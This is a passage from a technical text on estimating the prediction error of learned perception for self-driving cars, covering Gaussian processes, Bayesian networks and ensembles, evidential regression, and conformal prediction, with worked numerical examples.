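Every calculation so far assumes that the car stays the same during testing. But developers update their software often, and a retrained network may fail on inputs that the old one handled. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested, so each new version needs some road testing of its own. Waymo added about 220 million driverless miles in the 18 months to June 2026, or about 12 million a month. At that pace, it would have to freeze its software for almost six months to complete even the 69-million-mile test, and for nearly two years to complete the RAND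 test. A company cannot wait that long to fix a fault such as cars driving into closed freeway lanes.

A less strict approach, from Zhao and colleagues, carries over part of the old evidence by letting the engineer state a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles and supports the claim of matching human drivers. If φ is 1, the new version needs no further miles. Even if φ is 0.99, it needs 19 million, and if φ is 0.8, it needs 170 million. That last figure is more than the old version needed from the start, because the old version started with a strong prior about its design, while the new one has only the weaker assurance that it is probably no worse. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

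Waymo's crash statistics combine all its software releases, with recent ones counting for more because the fleet has grown. The company argues that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for a statistical comparison, and that it decides whether each release is safe enough by testing it against set criteria before deployment. On this view, the crash record is evidence about the process that produces the releases, which is a reasonable use of it if that process stays much the same. However, a good average over past releases does not rule out a bad update, which would reach every car at about the same time.

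Staged deployment limits that risk. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which a new system starts with little exposure, and each period of safe operation supports a conservative prediction for a limited period ahead. A hidden fault can therefore do the least harm early on, when the evidence is weakest.

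## Nonlinear regression that estimates its own error

Crash statistics and coverage tests describe a system's record over many cases, but not the likely error in a prediction from a single image. Regression fits a function that predicts a number, such as a distance, from an input, such as an image, and nonlinear regression allows that function to curve. Several methods attach an error estimate to each prediction. Some estimate only the noise in the data, while others also try to estimate the uncertainty in the model itself.

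### A network with two outputs

The simplest method gives the network a second output. For an image x, the network outputs a mean μ(x), which is its distance estimate, and a variance σ²(x), which describes how widely true distances should scatter around that estimate. Engineers train both outputs together by minimising the average over the training images of

½ ln σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))²/(2σ²(x)),

where y is the distance measured by lidar. Apart from a constant, this loss is the negative logarithm of the normal density at y, so minimising it finds the outputs that make the training data most probable.

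The loss penalises a variance that is too small or too large. Suppose the network's distance estimate is wrong by 2 metres. A predicted standard deviation of 1 metre gives a loss of 2.00, and one of 5 metres gives 1.69. The loss is lowest, at 1.19, for a standard deviation of 2 metres, because setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives σ² = (y − μ)². Over many similar images, the best variance is therefore the average squared error. A network can thus learn to predict larger errors in rain, even though nobody labelled any image with the size of its error.

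But the loss is computed only on the training images. If none of them shows fog, training does not constrain the variance that the model predicts for foggy images.

The estimate can also mislead under the training conditions. The average squared error is the noise variance plus the square of the bias, which is the systematic part of the error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the network overestimates distances on steep hills by 2 metres, the learned variance on hills is 1 + 4 = 5, a standard deviation of about 2.2 metres. The interval may be wide enough, but an engineer who attributed all of this variance to noise might buy a better camera when more training images of hills would remove most of the error. If a network is flexible enough to memorise its training images, its learned variance will be too small, because it shrinks towards zero along with the training errors.

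*Position* shows bias being mistaken for noise in a simulation where the true noise is known. On the left of the input range, the true function oscillates rapidly with almost no noise, and on the right it is smooth but noisy. A group of two-output networks failed to fit the oscillations. Their noise estimate included the resulting error, and their estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low where their predictions were most wrong.

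### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Engineers specify it mainly through a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

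where s² is the prior variance and ℓ, the length scale, is roughly the distance over which the function's values stay closely related.

Suppose engineers want to know the camera network's average error at each distance it reports. Their prior for this error has a mean of zero, a standard deviation of 1 metre and a length scale of 10 metres. They have tested the network only at a reported 30 metres, where 400 images gave an average overestimate of 2 metres. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 2 metres, the standard deviation of the average is 2/√400 = 0.1 metres, so the noise variance is 0.01.

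The measurement y then has a variance of 1 + 0.01, and its covariance with f(x), the average error at some other distance x, is k. Subtracting ky/1.01 from f(x) leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with y. For jointly normal quantities, uncorrelated means independent, so the measurement provides no information about the remainder. The posterior for f(x) therefore has

mean = ky/1.01 and variance = 1 − k²/1.01.

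| Reported distance | Length scales from the test | k | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0 | 1 | 1.98 m | 0.10 m |
| 40 m | 1 | 0.607 | 1.20 m | 0.80 m |
| 50 m | 2 | 0.135 | 0.27 m | 0.99 m |
| 60 m | 3 | 0.011 | 0.02 m | 1.00 m |

One length scale from the test, the standard deviation has already risen to 0.80 metres, and at three length scales it is almost exactly the prior value of 1 metre. A Gaussian process returns to its prior uncertainty away from the data, but a two-output network may not.

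With n measurements, the calculation uses a matrix K of the kernel values between every pair of tested inputs and a vector k(x) of the kernel values between x and each tested input. With noise variance σₙ² and identity matrix I,

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y and σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k(x).

The standard calculation takes time that grows with the cube of n, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long. Approximations are faster, but Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found even a scalable version hard to train on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Gaussian processes suit problems with a few inputs, such as predicting a car's braking from speed, slope and road temperature. Engineers generally use neural networks for camera images.

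### A bound for every input at once

The posterior standard deviation gives a credible interval for one input at a time. A safety proof needs a function η(x) for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) for every x at once.

The difference matters because the car's actions affect which inputs occur. An interval that fails at one speed in a thousand offers little protection if the planner can choose that speed.

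One way to get such a bound starts with a grid of, say, 1,000 inputs, each allowed a failure probability of one in a million. The probability of at least one failure is then at most the sum, 0.001, even if the failures are related. With normal errors, this widens each interval only from ±3.3 to ±4.9 standard deviations.

Estimating the function between grid points requires an assumption about how fast it can change. The easiest assumption to interpret is a Lipschitz bound, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′|. For example, if the network's average error changes by at most 0.1 metres per metre of distance, and is exactly 2 metres at a distance of 30 metres, then it is between 1 and 3 metres at a distance of 40 metres.

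Most of the theory instead assumes that the true function lies in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space and has a norm of at most B there. This space contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred on different inputs, and the limits of such sums. A sum with weights aᵢ and centres xᵢ has a squared norm of Σ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), taken over all pairs. Functions that take large values, or that vary quickly compared with the length scale, have large norms.

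Srinivas and colleagues proved an influential bound of this kind in 2010. It has the form |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x), so the posterior standard deviation sets the shape of the bound and a single multiplier sets its size. Chowdhury and Gopalan reduced the multiplier in 2017 to

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R limits the noise and γ is the most information that the given number of measurements could provide about the function. The posterior in their bound uses a noise variance just above 1, whatever the real noise is. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, apply this result to build finite models of vehicles and other systems whose dynamics are unknown.

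Scaling σ(x) by a single multiplier makes the error bound looser than necessary, because prediction errors have two causes. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights h(x) = (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k(x). Part of its error comes from not having explored the function everywhere, and would remain even if every measurement were exact. The rest is the measurement noise multiplied by the weights. Far from the data, the weights are close to zero, so noise adds little error, but the older bounds make their largest allowance for noise there because σ(x) is large.

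*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk et al., 2026) bounds the two parts separately. Its bound is Bσ̃(x) plus a noise term, where σ̃²(x) = σ²(x) − σₙ²‖h(x)‖² removes the contribution of noise from the posterior variance. In the example, the weight at 40 metres is 0.607/1.01 = 0.60, so noise contributes a standard deviation of only 0.06 metres. If B = 3 and both approaches allow four standard deviations for noise, the separated bound is 3 × 0.795 + 4 × 0.06 ≈ 2.6 metres, ignoring a small correction for the grid, while a single multiplier gives (3 + 4) × 0.80 ≈ 5.6 metres. The larger figure exceeds the largest possible error, because with this B and a unit prior variance the function can never exceed 3 metres in size, so a prediction of 1.2 metres cannot be wrong by more than 4.2 metres.

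Teutsch and colleagues write that two other bounds from 2025, one by Reed and colleagues and one by Molodchyk and colleagues, also separate the two causes but hold for only one input at a time. Another 2025 bound, by Lahr and colleagues, holds with certainty when the noise has a known maximum, but bounds of that type tend to be very wide.

Teutsch and colleagues compared their bound with two older ones on up to 1,000 random measurements, repeating the test 100 times with B = 5 and δ = 0.001. The new bound was narrower than a widely used 2013 bound by Abbasi-Yadkori in every setting, with one, two or three inputs. A 2021 bound by Fiedler and colleagues was up to 7.5% narrower than the new one with few measurements, but its noise multiplier grows with the square root of their number, and it soon became the wider of the two. In a simulated control task with 1,000 measurements, the controller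 found a permitted action from more starting states with the new bound than with either older one, and achieved a lower value of the objective it was minimizing.

### When the bound does not hold

The usual assumption is that noise is sub-Gaussian, which means that large values become rare at least as fast as under a normal distribution. This includes any noise with a fixed maximum. Teutsch and colleagues also cover noise with heavier tails. However, if engineers know only the variance of this noise, the noise multiplier grows with the square root of the number of grid points instead of roughly with the logarithm, and the bound quickly becomes too wide to use. Their method also allows correlated noise, such as errors in consecutive camera images, if engineers can bound the correlations.

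The norm limit B is harder to justify because engineers cannot measure it directly. Jackson and colleagues propose calculating it from the function's largest value, but this does not work in general because a function with fast ripples can stay small everywhere and still have a very large norm.

A wrong kernel is the most serious problem, partly because the posterior variance does not depend on the measured values y. Suppose engineers test the network at reported distances of 30 and 34 metres, with a noise variance of 0.01 at each. The posterior standard deviation at 32 metres is 0.08 metres with a length scale of 10 metres, and 0.98 metres with a length scale of 1 metre. If the error really varies over 1 metre, perhaps because the software switches to a different image crop at about 32 metres, the estimate of 0.08 is too small by a factor of twelve, whatever the two measurements were. The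 theorem does not apply in this case, because its premise is false. Engineers often fit the length scale to the same data, but this helps only if those data show the rapid variation.

A Bayesian version of the bound does not need B because it assumes that the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, a 2025 survey, considers this an advantage for very smooth kernels, whose function space is much smaller than the range of functions the process can generate. But it recommends non-Bayesian bounds for guarantees that must hold robustly. That seems right for a safety case, since a regulator can dispute a stated limit on one function more easily than a claim that the function was drawn from a particular distribution. Both versions need a suitable kernel.

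### Putting the uncertainty in the weights

To get similar estimates from a network, researchers can treat its weights as unknown. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over the weights and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior given the training data. Each set of weights drawn from the posterior defines a complete network, so the sampled networks can serve as the candidates in the earlier formula that splits the variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods approximate it or replace it with something that takes less computation.

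| Method | What it computes | Cost on the vehicle | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Sets of weights sampled from the posterior | One pass and one stored set of weights per sample | Sampling is very slow for large networks |
| Variational inference | A simple distribution, often an independent normal one for each weight | About twice the weights and several passes | Often covers only one region of good weights |
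| Monte Carlo dropout | Predictions with random units switched off | One network, several passes | The spread depends heavily on the dropout rate |
| Laplace approximation | A normal distribution around the trained weights | A matrix calculation or several passes | Misses good weights far from the trained ones |
| Deep ensemble | Predictions of separately trained networks | One pass and one stored network per member | Members share the same data and blind spots |
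| Evidential regression | A distribution over the mean and variance | One pass | The size of the epistemic estimate is partly arbitrary |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves through the space of possible weights much as a ball rolls over a landscape, and accepts or rejects each new position so that the samples eventually follow the posterior. It makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. Variational inference is faster, but it restricts the approximation to a simple family of distributions, whose parameters are adjusted to match the posterior as closely as possible.

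Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network does not depend too much on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during use. If five passes over the same image give 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 metres, the estimate is 30 metres and the epistemic standard deviation is 1.4 metres. The method is easy to add to an existing network, but engineers have to choose or tune the dropout rate, and with a fixed rate the spread does not necessarily shrink as training data accumulate.

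The Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty in the trained weights from the curvature of the training loss around them. Suppose that, near its minimum, the negative logarithm of the posterior for one weight w is 50(w − 0.3)². Its second derivative is 100, so the approximation is a normal distribution with a variance of 1/100 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the distance output changes by 20 metres per unit of w, the epistemic standard deviation from that weight is 2 metres. Engineers can apply the method after ordinary training, and they often apply it only to the last layer.

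A deep ensemble is a set of networks, often five or ten, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Training is simple but must be repeated for each network. Running the networks in sequence on the vehicle can also cause a significant delay. If one pass takes 20 milliseconds, ten take 200, and a car at 15 m/s travels 3 metres in that time, almost half of the 6.4 metres to spare in the running example. Running the networks in parallel avoids this delay but needs more computing hardware and power. Engineers often compromise by sharing one copy of the computationally heavy image-processing layers and varying only the last few layers.

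### The dispute over evidential regression

Evidential regression trains one network to output a distribution over the possible means and variances, which avoids repeated passes. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses evidential learning because it estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in one pass, without the overhead of an ensemble. This is a strong advantage for a car with limited computing power.

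In the usual version, the network outputs four numbers for each input. γ is the predicted distance, while ν, α and β give an aleatoric variance of β/(α − 1) and an epistemic variance of β/((α − 1)ν). Averaging over all possible means and variances produces a bell-shaped distribution for the distance, a Student's t, and the basic training loss depends only on how well that distribution fits the data. Very different outputs can produce the same distribution, as in these cases with α = 3.

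| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

All three rows give the same predictions and therefore the same basic loss for every possible training set. No amount of data can show which row is right, even though the epistemic variance in the last row is four times that in the first. Engineers add a second term to the loss, called a regulariser, that selects one row, so the split depends on how they design and weight it.

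*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proves that this ambiguity exists and that other forms of evidential learning have related problems. It also compares evidential networks with a reference, obtained by training an ordinary network on 100 fresh datasets and recording how much its predictions varied. In a simple two-class simulation, the evidential estimates differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Changing the strength of the regulariser did not fix this. With one common loss and no regulariser, the outputs were still moving towards zero epistemic uncertainty after 15,000 passes through the data.

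*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) offers a more general explanation. A loss can reward honest probabilities for outcomes because the outcomes are observed. Epistemic uncertainty is a distribution over those probabilities, which are never observed, and no loss seems to reward reporting it faithfully. The paper concludes that learning epistemic uncertainty requires a prior.

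Jürgens and colleagues accept that evidential methods perform well at detecting unfamiliar inputs, because detection needs only a higher score for an unfamiliar image than for a familiar one. Bayesian estimates also depend on a prior, as supporters of evidential methods can point out, but that prior is explicit and Bayes' rule determines how fast evidence should outweigh it. The evidential regulariser has no such rule, so this defence is less persuasive. An evidential score can therefore be a reasonable warning signal if engineers test it on unfamiliar inputs, but they should not add its square root to a stopping distance as if it were a measured error in metres.

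### Comparisons under distribution shift

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of such methods under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on versions with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, each at five intensities. The methods included dropout, variational inference, ensembles of ten networks, and temperature scaling, which rescales a trained network's scores so that its confidence matches its accuracy on held-out data.

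Temperature scaling worked well on clean images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the distortion increased. Ensembles were the most accurate and best calibrated under strong distortion, and five members provided most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original under medium or strong shift, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone. But no method kept its accuracy or calibration under strong shift, and most methods were confidently wrong when networks trained on handwritten digits were shown pictures of letters. The study covered only classification, so it does not measure how wide an interval for distance should be.

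More recent work tests whether the estimates are the right size. *Position* does this for regression by training networks on 20 independent datasets, with ten random starts for each. The variation among all these networks reflects both the training data drawn and the random start. A deep ensemble captures only the effect of the random start, because all its members share one dataset. If different datasets contributed a variance of 3 square metres and different starts contributed 1, the full epistemic standard deviation would be 2 metres, but an ensemble would give 1 metre.

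In the experiment, every method tested underestimated the reference on both simulated and real data, including an ensemble of ten and ensembles whose members trained on different resamples of the data. The reference leaves out bias, so the true error could be even larger. *Position* recommends treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately on held-out data.

### Disagreement in larger networks

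Developers have generally improved networks by making them larger, but this can reduce the disagreement that ensembles use to estimate uncertainty. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with averages of several networks, which are certain to disagree less than single networks do. If the predictions of single networks have a standard deviation of 2 metres, the averages of 16 such networks have a standard deviation of only 2/√16 = 0.5 metres. Comparing the averages would therefore give a lower estimate of uncertainty, even in regions with no data. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like an average of many smaller ones.

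To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits, varying the width of the networks from one ensemble to the next. As the networks became wider, their disagreement fell on both digits and unfamiliar images, while accuracy barely changed. Kirsch then extracted ten different sub-networks from a single wide network and recovered much of the lost disagreement, which fits the hypothesis but does not prove it. The wider ensembles were slightly better at telling pictures of clothing from digits, even though they disagreed less on both, so the practical effect was mixed.

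Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the trend in networks that predict text. Across 72 comparisons of public models, their fitted curves show disagreement falling by 24% to 37% for each tenfold increase in model size. The avoidable error that remained after combining the members fell faster, by 42% to 53%, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of what the models still had to learn. The second result is less certain than the first because it depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is even for a perfect model.

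The two studies are compatible. A smaller epistemic estimate may be appropriate for a larger network because it has learned more, but the estimate's scale changes with the network. A car that brakes when disagreement exceeds 2 metres could stop responding to fog after a network upgrade, so engineers would need to set a new threshold for each network.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested a popular way to save money, training one network partway and then continuing with several copies. In their small text models, copies that separated halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than fully independent networks. Copies that shared one late-stage network and trained only small add-on sets of weights disagreed even less. The percentages may differ for camera networks, but a car maker that adapts five copies of one pretrained vision network should expect less disagreement than from five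 separate networks.

### A simulated car that stops when uncertain

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) studied whether such estimates can prevent crashes. In the CARLA driving simulator, their network chose only the steering angle, using small greyscale images from one forward-facing camera. All the training data came from clear weather at noon. They compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout, applying each only to the network's last layers.

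Their main measure, decision confidence, is the share of sampled networks whose steering angle is close to the chosen one. Relying on the average angle alone can be dangerous because, if half the samples steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average goes straight into it. The car slowed and alerted its operator when confidence fell below 0.7, and braked and handed over control when it fell below 0.6. It also slowed when a separate measure of disagreement was high.

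In one test, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. Under unfamiliar conditions, the network trained by variational inference collided in every run without the warnings, and with them its probability of staying safe rose to 0.90. In the conditions where it had trained, the car stayed safe in every run and never stopped to request help. The researchers give each probability a margin of error of 0.05, which requires 738 runs for 95% confidence. This number comes from the formula n > ln(2/γ)/(2θ²), where n is the number of runs, θ is the margin and γ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. The margin covers chance variation between simulated runs, but not the differences between CARLA and a real street. The researchers also set the warning thresholds after observing how uncertainty rose in simulated approaches to the obstacle, so the result does not show that the same thresholds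 would work elsewhere.

A second test, which did not use the warnings, measured how often each network took a roundabout exit without leaving its safe path. Across all weather conditions, the probability of staying on the safe path was 0.91 for variational inference, 0.77 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.58 for dropout. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, but it failed almost completely in rain. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes the fewest assumptions about the posterior, left the safe path more often than variational inference because its steering varied more.

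## Conformal prediction: error bounds without a model of the noise

Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks give useful error estimates only if their assumptions about priors, kernels or noise are roughly right. Conformal prediction replaces those assumptions with a ranking of the network's past errors, which it uses to calculate a bound on the next error that holds with a chosen probability. This guarantee applies to any network and any error distribution, as long as the next case comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends the method for autonomous systems because it treats the learned component as a black box and is fast enough to use in real time.

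### From ranked errors to a bound

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is larger when the prediction is worse. For the braking car, a suitable score is the overestimate, which is the network's distance minus the true distance.
2. Compute the score on K cases that played no part in training. These cases form the calibration set.
3. Sort the K scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a permitted failure probability δ and take the score at rank p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This score is the bound C.

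With 99 test images, the choice of δ has these effects.

| δ | (K + 1)(1 − δ) | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | The 95th smallest score |
| 0.01 | 99 | The largest score |
| 0.001 | 99.9, rounded up to 100 | No finite bound, because there is no 100th score |

Suppose the 95th smallest overestimate is 3.8 metres and the largest is 7.1 metres. When the network reports 30 metres, the pedestrian is at least 26.2 metres away with 95% probability, which is enough because the car needs 23.6 metres to stop. If 99% probability is required, the lower bound drops to 22.9 metres, so the car should slow down.

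A finite bound requires p ≤ K, which means K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. A 95% bound therefore needs at least 19 cases, a 99% bound 99 and a 99.9% bound 999. A failure probability of one in a million would take 999,999 cases, so conformal prediction does not avoid the shortage of data that makes rare failures hard to test.

The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the scores does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent scores from a single distribution are always exchangeable. If the K old scores and the new one are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to K + 1 among them. It is no larger than C, the p-th smallest old score, exactly when its own rank is p or lower. The probability of this is

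p/(K + 1) ≥ (K + 1)(1 − δ)/(K + 1) = 1 − δ.

Ties can only increase this probability. Without ties, it exceeds 1 − δ by less than 1/(K + 1), so the bound is hardly larger than it needs to be.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the network, so the guarantee holds even for a model that fits the data very badly, although the bound is then large (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). The calibration images must be separate from the training images because networks usually make smaller errors on images they have already seen. A variant called full conformal prediction uses all the data for both training and calibration, but it has to retrain the model for every candidate answer, which is impractical for a camera network.

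### The calibration set in hand

The 95% is marginal coverage, an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. An engineer has only one calibration set, which may by chance contain unusually small errors. If the cases are independent and the scores have a continuous distribution, the coverage from a random calibration set follows a Beta(p, K + 1 − p) distribution. This is because replacing each score with the probability of a smaller one turns the scores into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the p-th smallest of K such numbers has that distribution.

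With K = 99 and δ = 0.05, the distribution of true coverage is Beta(95, 5), with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give a true coverage below 95%, and about one in 40 gives less than 90%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a bad calibration set occurs. The tail matters for a fleet because all the cars would normally share one calibration, so a bad set would affect every car.

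More data narrows the distribution of coverage, and with 999 cases its standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. Engineers can also choose a higher-ranked score. With 99 cases, taking the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th gives a 96% chance of drawing a calibration set whose coverage is at least 95%. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues gives a simpler formula, which raises the level from 1 − δ to 1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)), where K is the number of calibration cases and β is the permitted chance of drawing a set whose coverage is below 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, β = 0.05 and 99 cases, the level exceeds 100%, so the formula gives no finite bound. With 999 cases it selects the 989th score, although the exact Beta calculation shows that the 961st is enough.

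These results require independent cases, a stronger condition than the exchangeability that marginal coverage requires. They also do not extend to full conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which the full method has zero coverage for nearly a fraction δ of large training sets.

### Coverage in each situation

Marginal coverage is also an average over situations, so it can be high even when coverage at night is poor. A car's bound could hold in 95% of all encounters and still fail in every encounter with a child at night, if those made up less than 5% of the total.

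Ideally, the bound would have 95% coverage for each individual image, but no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so the calibration set contains no error for the car's current image. Without an assumption that limits how much errors can differ between similar images, the error on this one could be any size. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates earlier proofs that a method with such a guarantee for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input.

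A weaker goal is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, without naming the groups in advance. A bound with 99.5% marginal coverage achieves this, because a group of that size with more than 5% misses would alone push the overall miss rate above 0.5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this goal with much shorter intervals on average, so the protection requires at least 199 calibration cases and a much wider interval.

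Naming the groups in advance makes the problem easier. If engineers calibrate separately for day and night, the guarantee holds for each. With 40 night images, the 95% bound for night driving is the 39th smallest night-time score. The guarantee does not extend to a smaller group within the night images, such as children. Dividing the data more finely requires many more cases. Five yes-or-no conditions create 32 groups, and a 99.9% bound for each would take almost 32,000 cases, including 999 from the rarest group.

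Scaling the scores lets the bound vary without dividing the data. Engineers divide each error by a predicted error size σ(x), rank the ratios, and multiply the ratio at the chosen rank by σ(x) for the new image. If that ratio is 2.5, the bound is 2.5 metres in clear air, where σ is 1 metre, and 7.5 metres in rain, where σ is 3 metres. A two-output network or an ensemble can supply σ. If σ is half the correct size everywhere, the ratios double and the bound stays the same. However, if σ is too small only in fog, the bound will be too small there, even though the marginal guarantee still holds.

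Conformalized quantile regression uses a network that predicts a lower and an upper limit for the distance. The score is how far the true distance lies outside those limits, and is negative when the distance lies between them. Engineers then move both limits outwards by the score at the chosen rank, or inwards if that score is negative.

### Bounds on a whole path

To drive around a pedestrian, a planner needs a prediction of their path over the next few seconds. The network's errors tend to grow the further ahead it predicts, and neighbouring errors resemble each other, so the errors at successive time steps are not exchangeable. Whole paths can be exchangeable if engineers record them in separate encounters under the same conditions. Each path then counts as one case, so 596 paths of 20 steps provide 596 cases, not 11,920.

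The simplest way to cover a whole path is a union bound, which adds the failure probabilities of the individual steps, as in extending a Gaussian process bound to a grid of inputs. For 95% coverage over 20 steps, each step gets a failure probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which requires at least 399 recorded paths, compared with 19 for a single step at 95%. The resulting regions are often too large because the sum treats failures at different steps as if they never overlapped, but a path that strays from its prediction at one step usually strays at the next.

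A single score for the whole path avoids this waste. Engineers multiply the error at each step by a weight and take the largest product as the path's score. Without weights, the errors at the last steps would dominate the score, and every step would get the same large radius. Each weight can be one divided by the largest error seen at that step in a separate set of paths. If those errors are 0.2 metres at the first step and 2 metres at the last, and the score at the chosen rank is 0.9, the radius grows from 0.18 to 1.8 metres along the path.

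Lindemann and colleagues compared the union bound with the single score on simulated pedestrians, using a network that predicted 20 steps over 2.5 seconds. With 596 calibration paths and a target of 95%, the union bound had to use the largest of the 596 errors at every step. Over 500 repetitions, its regions contained the whole path 99.4% of the time on average, compared with 94.6% for the single score, whose regions were smaller. Optimising the weights made the single score's regions smaller still without changing the coverage, but took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.0002.

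### Planning around the regions

Each region is a circle around the predicted position, and the planner assumes the pedestrian could be anywhere inside it. If the car must stay at least 1 metre from the pedestrian and the radius at some step is 1.8 metres, the plan must keep the car at least 2.8 metres from the predicted position at that step. By the triangle inequality, the car then keeps its 1-metre distance wherever in the circle the pedestrian is. If the circles contain the pedestrian's whole path with 95% probability, the plan is safe with at least that probability.

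A plan fixed at the start must avoid the large circles at later steps. Most planners instead recalculate at every step and carry out only the first action. The safety guarantee then requires only a joint bound on the one-step-ahead errors, which are smaller. Lindemann and colleagues describe a simulated robot that avoided three pedestrians with both methods but took a less cautious route when it replanned.

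The guarantee holds only if the planner can always find an allowed route. In a crowd, the circles may block every route. Lindemann and colleagues call a full solution to this an open problem, so a vehicle needs a fallback such as stopping. The permitted failure rate applies to each encounter. With 95% coverage and 100 encounters a day, about five pedestrians a day would leave their circles. Most would not be hit, but the guarantee alone cannot rule out an average of about five collisions a day.

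### When pedestrians react to the car

Calibration assumes that pedestrians will behave as they did in the recorded encounters. But once the car uses the calibrated regions, it may brake earlier or pass at a greater distance, and people may respond by crossing sooner or stepping back. Their paths then come from a different distribution, and the regions may no longer contain them as often as intended. Recalibrating on the new paths changes the regions, which changes the car's behaviour again.

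Lindemann and colleagues expect the effect to be modest when a car drives cautiously enough that pedestrians hardly need to react. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) found a much larger effect in simulations of vehicles that all avoided one another. With three vehicles and a permitted miss rate of 10%, regions from a single calibration missed the true position in 40.4% of predictions. Recalibrating over four rounds, with the same total number of calibration runs, reduced the miss rate to 11.0%. Retraining the predictor in each round as well reduced it to 7.1%. Vehicles collided in 2.3% of runs with one calibration, 1.0% with repeated calibration and none with retraining, compared with 35.2% when they ignored uncertainty.

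The shift can also make the regions too large. In a test with two vehicles, only one of which used conformal regions, regions calibrated once missed 0.3% of positions, although 15% was allowed. The vehicle using them had no collisions in 200 runs but reached its goal in time in only 90.5% of them, partly because the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With recalibration and retraining, it succeeded in 97% of runs and collided in 1.5%, or only three runs.

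Repeated calibration converges if each adjustment causes a smaller one. For example, if making the radius 1 metre larger changes other people's behaviour enough to move the next calibrated radius by 0.5 metres, the following changes are at most 0.25 and 0.125 metres. If the first response is 1.2 metres instead, the changes may grow. Binny and Dixit prove convergence under a condition of this kind, but in their three-vehicle test without retraining, the regions began to change again when the researchers continued past the stopping point. A stable radius over a few rounds is therefore weak evidence of convergence.

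Recalibrating on real human reactions also exposes people to a car whose prediction regions are not yet valid. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) avoids this by alternating between planning a robot's route and recalibrating on simulated human reactions to that route. The result depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces those reactions.

### Correcting for a known or limited shift

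Reweighting can correct the bound when only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose 90% of calibration images come from daytime, but the car will do half its driving at night, when errors are larger. The ordinary bound would be too small. Weighted conformal prediction weights each score by the probability of its input in use divided by that input's probability in calibration. Here each night image counts nine times as much as a day image, and the weighted ranking gives a larger bound.

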